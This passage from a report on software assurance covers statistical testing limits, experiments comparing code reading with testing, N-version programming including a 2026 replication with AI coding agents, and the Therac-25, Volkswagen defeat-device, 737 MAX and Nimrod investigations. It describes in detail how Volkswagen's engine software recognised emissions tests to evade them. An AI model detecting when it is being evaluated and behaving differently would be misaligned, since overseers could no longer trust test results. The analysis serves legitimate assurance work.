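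This number matters most for products with long lives. The table gives Bertolino and Strigini's figures for the chance that a system's software never fails in its lifetime, at different failure rates per use.

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10 million | Fails 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a reactor | 60 | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
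| Critical system in a fleet of 400 airliners | 3.6 million flights | About 0% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion trips | About 0% | About 0% | 5% |

Even if a car maker could prove a failure rate of one in a billion trips, it would still have to expect a failure. But if the program has a 90% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing in any of the three systems. Modest confidence that a program is perfect can therefore be more useful than proof that its failure rate is extremely low.

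The two kinds of evidence also combine. Since a perfect program never fails, Rushby writes, in a simplified form:

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

Reviews and proofs reduce the chance that the software is imperfect, and testing reduces the chance that it fails if it is. Nuclear regulators typically assume that the software is imperfect and ask for testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If they accepted that careful development left only a 10% chance of imperfection, testing could meet the same target by showing that the software fails less than once in 100 emergencies, which takes about 300 tests.

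Aviation does the reverse, giving no formal credit for testing complete aircraft and relying on DO-178 to make the software perfect. If DO-178 alone explained the good safety record, software at the most critical level would have only about one chance in a billion of being imperfect. Rushby doesn't believe this. He judges from known incidents that recent software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If testing complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, DO-178 may leave one chance in 10,000 that the software is imperfect. That would still be a remarkable achievement, but the figure is a rough guess.

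*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applied the idea to a design like that of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The station's main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is perfect. A much simpler, hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down. Two complex programs might fail on the same difficult emergency, so assessors can't simply multiply their failure rates. But whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency occurs, so assessors could multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the simple one is imperfect, if they knew both numbers.

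In Littlewood and Rushby's worked example, the main system fails once in 1,000 emergencies and the simple one has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, which gives a one in 100,000 chance that both fail in an emergency. They add one in 100,000 for mistakes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as an emergency, for a total of two in 100,000. Better testing and more proof would reduce only the first of these two figures. A backup that can shut down a reactor can also do so when nothing is wrong, so designers also have to weigh the risk of false alarms.

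One objection to the probability of perfection is that it rests on judgement, because nobody can count how often a particular program is imperfect in the way a tester can count its failures. Littlewood and Rushby agree that their figures represent assessors' beliefs, and that assessors had no experience of judging such probabilities. A company's record with similar programs is the natural evidence, but it is limited evidence even when the record is perfect. If a method has produced n perfect programs out of n, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next one is imperfect is 1/(n + 2). Ten successes leave a chance of about 8%, and a chance of one in 10,000 would take nearly 10,000 successes. It is also hard to know whether the earlier programs were perfect or had faults that nobody had yet found.

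Researchers have tried to make the judgement more disciplined. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, model how the probability of perfection should rise as a system runs without failing. But *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* found that practitioners had not adopted this use of correctness claims, although many researchers had argued for it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, was still asking what regulators should do when expensive analyses that rate accidents as improbable enough so often turn out to be wrong.

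This is a strong objection to any exact figure, but DO-178 relies on the same kind of judgement without giving it a number. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it. Bertolino and Strigini also warn against skipping the tests, however good the proof. Engineers delivered the first Space Shuttle software with a fault that had more than a one in 100 chance of disrupting its start-up, and even a short series of realistic tests can expose a program that unreliable.

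### Targets that testing can reach

The rule of three gives the amount of clean evidence that each claim needs, if all its assumptions hold.

| Claim | Evidence without a failure | Time if run continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 uses | 300 tests | Depends on the test |
| Less than once in 1,000 emergencies (Sizewell B's main software) | 3,000 tests | Depends on the test |
| Less than once in 10,000 emergencies | 30,000 tests | Seven months at ten minutes a test |
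| Less than once in 100,000 hours (aviation's "major" failures) | 300,000 hours | 34 years on one machine, or four months on 100 |
| Less than once in 10 million hours ("hazardous") | 30 million hours | 34 years on 100 machines |
| Less than once in a billion hours ("catastrophic") | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years on 100 machines |

Testing alone is therefore enough for a program that can acceptably fail once in 1,000 uses, and for an emergency system that rarely has to act. Littlewood and Rushby thought testing could give strong evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands, and British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume a lower rate for safety-critical software. The limit depends on the cost of testing, and Littlewood and Strigini deny ever proposing a fixed one.

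A learned model can be cheap to test, so an auditor might run a million independent prompts without a failure and put the failure rate below three in a million. For a service that answers 100 million questions a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. This may be acceptable if a failure is a wrong date, but not if it is advice that kills someone. The figure also covers only ordinary use, since people who are trying to make the model fail don't choose their prompts at random. The auditor also has to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model.

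Inspection cannot easily add to an auditor's confidence either, because nobody can read a large model's numbers well enough to argue that it is probably perfect. The first factor in Rushby's formula therefore stays close to one, and testing has to supply all the evidence. Engineers could instead treat the model like Sizewell B's complex system and pair it with a simple program that they can check thoroughly. For a sterilizer, that program would keep the door locked until an independent thermometer had shown 121 °C for 15 minutes. Chatbots have no equivalent check, because no short program can decide, for example, whether legal advice is sound.

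## What experiments and failure records show

Statisticians can calculate how much confidence a run of tests without failures justifies, but not whether an engineer should use a spare week to test a program or to read its code. Experiments with working programmers and students partly answer that second question.

### Readers against testers

Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987) reports a classic experiment with 42 advanced students, in two groups, and 32 professionals who wrote satellite software for NASA and had ten years' experience on average. The four short programs, of 145 to 365 lines, were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a database of publications. They contained 34 faults in total. The researchers had planted some of the faults in two of the programs, and the original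 programmers had made the rest.

Each person worked on three programs and used a different method on each:

- **Code readers** had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece did, built up a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
- **Functional testers** had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code. They tried typical inputs of each kind, and inputs at the limits.
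- **Structural testers** had the code and wrote tests until they had run every statement, or nearly every one. Only then did they see the specification and check the results against it.

| Average faults found per program | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 29 students | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 13 students | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

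The professionals found the most faults by reading code, and found them faster that way, at 3.3 an hour against 1.8 for either functional or structural testing. This surprised them, because they mostly used functional testing at work and thought it the most effective. In the larger student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both did better than structural testing. The differences in the smaller student group could easily be due to chance.

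If anything, the comparison put the readers at a disadvantage, because the researchers had left out the comments that programmers normally write to explain their code. A reader who finds a fault also knows where it is, while a tester still has to look for the cause.

Still, people found only half the faults on average, and the share they found depended more on the program than on the method. The professionals found about three quarters of the faults in the list functions but little more than a quarter of those in the database. Experience made only a modest difference. The most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years of experience, found 5.0 faults per program, and the most junior found 3.9.

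### Different methods, different faults

Code readers were best at finding interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. They found nearly half of these, while the testers found between a quarter and a third. For example, the text formatter filled its empty input buffer with the letter z, and therefore ignored any line that began with a z. A reader can see this in the code, but a tester will find it only if a line in the test input happens to start with z.

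Functional testers found two thirds of the control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch, while the other groups found less than half. In one such fault, when a user asked the database to add a record that already existed, the database overwrote the old record instead of reporting an error. A tester who works through the error conditions listed in the specification will probably try adding a duplicate record.

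Structural testers did worst on omissions, as one would expect when tests are drawn from the code. They found no omissions in 44% of their sessions.

The testers also overlooked failures visible on their screens. Their tests made about 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed only 70% of those. One error message read "word to long", and nearly three quarters of the testers whose tests produced it did not report the spelling mistake. If testers notice only 70% of visible failures, 300 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of about 1.4% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

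The participants also had to judge when they were done. The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. The code readers' estimates followed their real results quite closely, but the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their real results. A company that tests only outputs may therefore have a poor idea of how many faults it has missed, which matters to a regulator that relies on the company's own judgement.

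This experiment is not evidence that reading beats testing in general. Each person worked alone for a few hours on a program small enough to hold in mind, and a program a thousand times longer is much harder to read but not necessarily harder to run. Basili and Selby also cite two earlier experiments with different results. In Myers's, testing and team reviews of the code did equally well, and in Hetzel's, reading did worse than testing, though neither used Basili and Selby's reading technique. Also, every fault in their own experiment was in the code, whereas Rushby found that nearly all flight software failures came from faults in the requirements.

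The more useful result is that the methods found different kinds of faults. This supports the specialists who want several kinds of evidence, although Basili and Selby tested the methods only separately, not in combination.

### Checking one program against another

Working out the right answer to every test by hand is slow, so some engineers proposed having two teams write the same program, running both versions on a huge number of inputs, and assuming that the answer is right whenever the programs agree. This works only if the teams rarely make the same mistake.

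In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program checked radar readings against 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

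Individually, the versions were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed on almost 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a one in seven chance of passing 200 tests.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program, and these were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers.

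Students who had never met wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California, failed on all of them. Each program produced 241 separate results for each input. If both versions got the same results wrong, an engineer who used version 20 to check version 8 might have seen few or no disagreements on those inputs. Version 19 would have been a much better checker because it failed on only one of the 323, but nobody could have known to choose it without already knowing the right answers.

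Comparing the outputs of two programs still catches some faults, but engineers can't assume that it catches nearly all of them. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its programs disagreed.

Critics can fairly object that the programmers were students and that the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that many of the students had already worked as programmers, and that the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They also thought the size was realistic, because few companies would pay to duplicate more than their most critical functions. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the calculations predict, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method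 still attacked the paper, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused those supporters of misstating what the paper said.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems with 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. More than half of those 48 never failed in a million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

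The most common mistake again concerned geometry. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would hold them. Faulty programs from different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, as 87 of 158 such pairs did.

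Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. This result comes from one small problem, and the models probably learned from much of the same text. Models in many other uses of AI probably share training text too, so an auditor who has one model grade another's answers should not count their agreement as two independent opinions.

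### What coverage is worth

Aviation regulators put more weight on structural coverage than anyone else. Basili and Selby found no correlation between the share of statements people tested and the number of faults they found, but nearly everyone had tested almost all the statements, so there was little variation to learn from. They also used the weakest measure of coverage, the one aviation regulators require at Level C.

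Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, studied stricter coverage criteria, including MC/DC, on more realistic software. They took four parts of cockpit display and flight guidance systems made by Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of an infusion pump. They made up to 250 faulty copies of each, with one small change per copy, such as a swapped operator. They then used a tool to generate tests designed to reach full coverage, and compared these with the same number of random tests.

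On the four aircraft systems, tests built to satisfy MC/DC or the two simpler coverage measures generally did worse than random tests, finding up to 41% fewer faults when the tester looked only at the outputs. They did as well as random tests or better on the other three systems, but still usually found fewer than half the faults.

One reason is that a test can exercise a condition without showing its effect. In the aircraft's fire software, MC/DC for the decision to release the gas takes four tests. A programmer could split that decision into two steps, first working out whether there is smoke or heat, and then releasing the gas if there is and the system is armed. Three tests are then enough: armed with smoke, disarmed with heat, and armed with neither. None of them checks that heat alone releases the gas, because the system is disarmed in the only test with heat. Gay, Rajan and colleagues,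 in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, call this kind of restructuring a way to "cheat" the measure.

A newer version called Observable MC/DC closes part of this gap by requiring each condition's effect to reach a result the tester can check. Tests that met this requirement generally found at least as many faults as random tests.

These findings are less damaging to DO-178C than they look, because the tool wrote its tests from the code and DO-178C counts only tests based on requirements. The experiment gives a good reason for that rule. Coverage was also useful for checking tests produced in other ways. When the researchers generated random tests and kept a subset that preserved full coverage, that subset sometimes found up to 13% more faults than an equal number of ordinary random tests.

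Elsewhere, the evidence that tests covering more code find more faults is mixed. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, pointed out that larger sets of tests both cover more code and find more faults. Once they allowed for the number of tests, the remaining correlation was only low to moderate, according to the conclusions quoted in Never Work in Theory (2021). *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes a study by Kochhar and colleagues, who used the development history of two real systems and found a moderate correlation in one and a strong one in the other. For tests written by AI, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports a weak to moderate link with finding real bugs, and hardly any among tests from the same model. Low coverage is a reliable sign that something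 has gone untested, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good.

### Recalls of medical devices

In the best-known count of failures in the field, FDA analyzed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software. In 192 of the 242, the makers had introduced the fault while changing the software after its first release.

This is the count behind FDA's advice to retest after changes, but it doesn't mean that a typical change is riskier than a first release. If a device goes through 30 updates, each could be much safer than the original release and together they could still cause most of the recalls. To compare the two, FDA would need to know how many changes caused no trouble, which a list of recalls doesn't show.

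The change may also come from someone other than the device maker. Fu describes an antivirus update that wrongly flagged part of Windows as malicious, causing computers to restart repeatedly. It disabled 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at one New York hospital, and about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery. Device makers could not have caught this problem by testing their products before release.

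Fu also collected figures for other periods. Software caused 6% of recalls from 1983 to 1997 and 11.3% from 1999 to 2005. In that second period, the yearly number of recalls affecting devices that contain software rose from 118 to 273. From 2002 to 2010, there were 537 recalls of software-based devices, covering more than 1.5 million units, counting a unit each time it was recalled.

This may not reflect a decline in quality, because makers were also putting software into many more products. By 2006, more than half the devices on the American market involved software. If twice as many devices contain software, its share of recalls could double without any program getting worse. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of devices in use and how long people used them, and the recall counts include neither.

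It is also hard to decide what counts as a software failure. In one of Fu's cases, a hospital's image archive sometimes displayed another company's CT scans as mirror images, which could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body. The archive's maker blamed the connection between the two products, each of which might have passed all of its own tests. The figures also stop in 2010, before most devices based on machine learning reached the market, so they don't show how those devices perform.

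### Aviation's record

Aviation's record looks far better. Rushby reported that, as of 2011, nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when pilots lost track of their position and flew sound aircraft into mountains or the ground. A warning system that depends on software has largely ended these accidents.

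The "no crash" record leaves out one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that Rushby mentions, in which software was involved. In one of these incidents, false signals from the engines' thrust reversers during take-off made an aircraft retract its slats, which help the wings produce lift. Investigators also attributed the 1997 crash of a Korean Air flight in Guam partly to a wrongly configured database in the air traffic control system on the ground. Whether this was a software error depends on how broadly the term is defined.

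Whether the record of no crashes ascribed to software held after 2011 also depends on what counts as a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, as designed. The crashes count if a software error is any software behavior that causes disaster, but not if it is only code that departs from its specification. Passengers have little reason to care about the distinction. The crashes fit Rushby's view that the danger lies in the requirements, and they are a reason to doubt that "no crash ascribed to software" was ever a good measure of whether aircraft software is safe.

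### Why the two records are hard to compare

Aviation's stricter inspection of code under DO-178 may work better than FDA's looser approach, but comparing 242 recalls to zero crashes cannot establish that.

Device recalls and plane crashes are different kinds of events, since a company can recall a device for a fault that has hurt nobody. The closest equivalent to a recall in aviation is a regulator's order to correct a fault in aircraft already in service, and aviation's count of those would not be zero. Airlines also record their flying hours, so analysts can calculate an accident rate, but nobody keeps a similar total for infusion pumps. Deaths caused by a pump are also easier to miss than crashes, because a patient who dies after an overdose was often seriously ill already and the hospital may never suspect the pump.

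The products also differ. Medical devices are more varied than airliners, and the person in charge of one may be a nurse with several other patients, whereas two trained pilots can often take over when an aircraft system fails.

Rushby thinks DO-178 is effective, but he lists other explanations for aviation's record. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Aircraft makers have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Investigators study every accident, and later rules reflect what they learn. Fu reports a widespread belief among software engineers that device makers often ignore well-known techniques, so the two industries might have had different records even under the same rules.

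Some of the flaws in the incident reports were so glaring that Rushby wondered how they had got through DO-178B. One of his explanations is that the rules are not a strong guarantee by themselves and that experience and culture had been making up for their weakness. Outsourcing could test this explanation. By 2011, aircraft companies were sending a great deal of software work to contractors with no such tradition and supervising them less closely than before, while the rules stayed the same. If the contractors' software had more faults, that would suggest that software quality had depended heavily on culture. The companies have the data to check this but don't publish it.

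## What accident and fraud investigations found

Accidents, lawsuits and criminal cases sometimes force companies to reveal what they checked before they sold a product and what they missed.

### Therac-25: a fault that depended on typing speed

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. As Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown.

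The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam with about 100 times the current, because the equipment that shaped the X-rays absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could burn straight through the patient.

The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing routines from older machines.

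AECL mostly tested the complete machine and did only a "small amount" of separate software testing on a simulator. Its quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, that many hours without a dangerous failure would support an upper limit of about one dangerous failure per 900 hours. But in its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason. It excluded programming errors from the analysis on the grounds that testing and field use had already reduced them.

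According to ComputingCases.org's *FDA*, the FDA cleared the machine as equivalent to ones already on sale because AECL had based its software on theirs. The new machine therefore benefited from the earlier software's record, even though it lacked the earlier machines' locks.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed that the settings were verified. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed a key to continue, as operators routinely did, because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads on a small spot, instead of the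 prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April, the same sequence of events occurred with another patient at the hospital, who also died.

The program started setting the beam's magnets when the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen. Setting them all took about eight seconds, but the program checked for corrections only while setting the first one. If an operator made a correction after that and returned the cursor to the bottom before the eight seconds were up, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

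AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could reproduce it, though he needed some practice to type fast enough. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained that typing speed mattered.

Students at the University of Chicago had been triggering the same fault for years on a Therac-20. Whenever a new class started using the machine, fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, because beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Testing with a wider range of users could therefore have exposed the fault. Nobody knew about it at the time, but protective circuits in the older hardware kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

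The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. While waiting for the operator, the program kept adding one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments.

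A careful reader of the code could have found this mistake without running the program. A tester pressing the button at random moments would need about 765 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once, and would then have to notice that the turntable was out of place. Ed Miller of the FDA thought testing was unlikely to find every fault that depended on such exact timing. These machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and hospitals without an accident.

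Reading the Therac-25's code would not have shown that the machine was safe. After the accidents, AECL hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the program. The consultant found no faulty path in the code that controlled the beam's energy and scanning, but the code was complex and time was short, so the consultant could not express much confidence in it. AECL added hardware locks for both functions. Leveson and Turner doubted that anyone could be sure even of the parts the consultant called straightforward.

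AECL's confidence in its repairs also delayed the discovery. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It then changed the design and claimed this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, hospital staff dismissed the machine as a cause, partly because of that figure. AECL assured them in writing that an overdose was impossible.

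FDA reviewers later caught a mistake in the process evidence for AECL's corrected software. The test results AECL submitted showed that the correction didn't work, and the company replied that a technician had filled in the form wrongly.

### Volkswagen: software that recognized the test

Volkswagen's cars would have failed an emissions test if they had run as they did on the road, so its engineers programmed them to run differently during the test. In the official American test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds for about 31 minutes, and instruments measure the exhaust. Because the conditions are public, anyone can check the result, but manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

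The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on manufacturers' descriptions of their designs as well as on exhaust tests. Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees* (2017), a transcript of the criminal charges, explains that a manufacturer had to describe every element of the design that could change how the emission controls worked. ICCT (2016), a research organization that studies vehicle pollution, adds that the manufacturer had to justify each element and list what it sensed. But EPA depended on manufacturers to describe their designs honestly, and Volkswagen left out the software that recognized the test.

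ICCT had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on real roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five California routes covering cities, highways and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. On the official test cycle in a California laboratory, both cars emitted about half the limit or less.

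The third car met the limit on most routes and exceeded it only in the hills, where its emissions were about ten times the limit. This made it harder to blame the instruments or road driving in general. Cold engines could not explain the gap either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually run cleaner.

The choice of roads still affected the results. One of the Volkswagens was also driven nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so researchers who had tested only those stretches might have concluded that the car met the limit.

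Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested, and their measurements could not show why two of them polluted so much. Regulators spent the next year and a half trying to find the cause. Volkswagen employees gave them data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The regulators tested cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a separate set of engine settings for tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty over about 590,000 cars sold in the United States and accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

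Contag, Li and colleagues then examined how the deception worked in *How They Did It*, a study of the program in the engine's control computer, made by the supplier Bosch. If the temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges when the engine started, the program treated the drive as a possible test and kept the emission controls working. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. On the American city test, a car covers about 17.8 km in 31 minutes, so a car that has gone 30 km in that time cannot be on that test. Once the drive no longer matched any test stored in the program, the program could switch to settings that polluted more. If it misjudged a drive, it would usually leave the controls on while the car was on the road, so the mistake would not show up in a test.

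Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these mistakes were damaging parts of the exhaust system by keeping cars in test mode too long. They added a check of the steering wheel so the program would recognize tests better, since a driver has no reason to steer when the car is on rollers. Contag and colleagues found the check in software for the Passat that Volkswagen released in December 2014, when California was already investigating.

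Someone reading Bosch's code might have missed the deception. Bosch's documents called the test-recognition function a "customer-specific acoustic condition", as if it had to do with engine noise. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that car makers wrote any of the code. Volkswagen chose the values that determined which driving patterns the program recognized and what the engine then did. To detect the deception, a reader would have needed the code, those values and some reason to suspect the noise function.

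Once the researchers knew what to look for, they wrote a tool that analysed 924 versions of the software in less than two minutes each on average. It found a possible test-recognition function in 406 of them, and in 333 of these at least one test pattern was active. The researchers got the software from car enthusiasts and a Volkswagen repair site, so these figures don't show what share of all cars had such a function. The tool searched only for programs that compared time with distance, so it could not have found the simpler, timer-based device that the researchers discovered by hand in a Fiat.

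Wider testing was a cheaper way to expose Volkswagen than code analysis. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers, put the project's award at about $69,000. Running the cars on rollers with an unannounced pattern of speeds might also have worked, at least until the engineers prepared for it. The code analysis explained how the cheating worked and made it possible to check many other cars much faster than road testing could.

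### Boeing 737 MAX: code that followed a bad requirement

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

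On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described in its final report (2019) how MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A false sensor reading set off MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

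Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its engineers assumed, as industry guidelines allowed, that pilots would recognize the resulting movement and correct it within seconds. They therefore rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", and accepted a design that depended on a single sensor.

Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, the flight control software on the 737 MAX, was too narrow. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported that Boeing had simulated the unwanted tail movement MCAS could produce, but not the sensor failure that could trigger it. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening. According to a report by the transport committee of the US House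 of Representatives (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and called the result catastrophic.

Pilots could sometimes handle the fault. The same Lion Air aircraft had it on the previous flight, when an extra pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. But a safety assessment has to cover crews without a third pilot.

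Comparing the MCAS code with its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the code largely did what the specification required. But an ordinary check against the specification should have caught a fault in another part of the software. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the supplier's software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and postponed the correction. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

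Design inspection could still have helped if the reviewers had questioned the requirements. The House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The original version of MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if the measured forces on the aircraft were also high. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and removed the force requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of regulators, found that the documents Boeing sent to the FAA, which relied partly on company-employed reviewers, included no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

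A reviewer with the full design might have caught the problem with MCAS. Testers might also have caught it by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a failed sensor and every alarm the failure would cause. More tests of MCAS against its specification would not have caught it, because MCAS met the specification.

### Nimrod: a safety argument that nobody challenged

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. Software played no part in the accident, but the aircraft had an assurance case, like those the FDA later asked infusion pump makers to write.

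The danger had built up over decades. The original design put a hot duct close to fuel pipes, and engineers later added another hot duct and in-flight refuelling equipment. Each change made it more likely that fuel would reach a hot surface.

BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. Its engineers rated a fire as improbable in the compartment where the accident's fire probably started. They also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", meaning they had not finished assessing them. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work, and an outside company meant to give independent advice did not stop it.

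Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, which gave them reason to look harder.

More routine flights would probably not have revealed the danger, since Nimrods had refuelled in the air many times without catching fire. An engineer inspecting the compartment, or good drawings of it, could have found the danger by asking where leaking fuel would go and what it would touch. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed the problem, and called the safety case the best chance to prevent the accident.

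He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to show that the aircraft was safe. FDA's reviewers of infusion pumps could face the same problem. A manufacturer has a strong incentive to conclude that its own pump is safe, so its argument is useful only if someone tries hard to find flaws in it.

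### Requirements, known tests and old records

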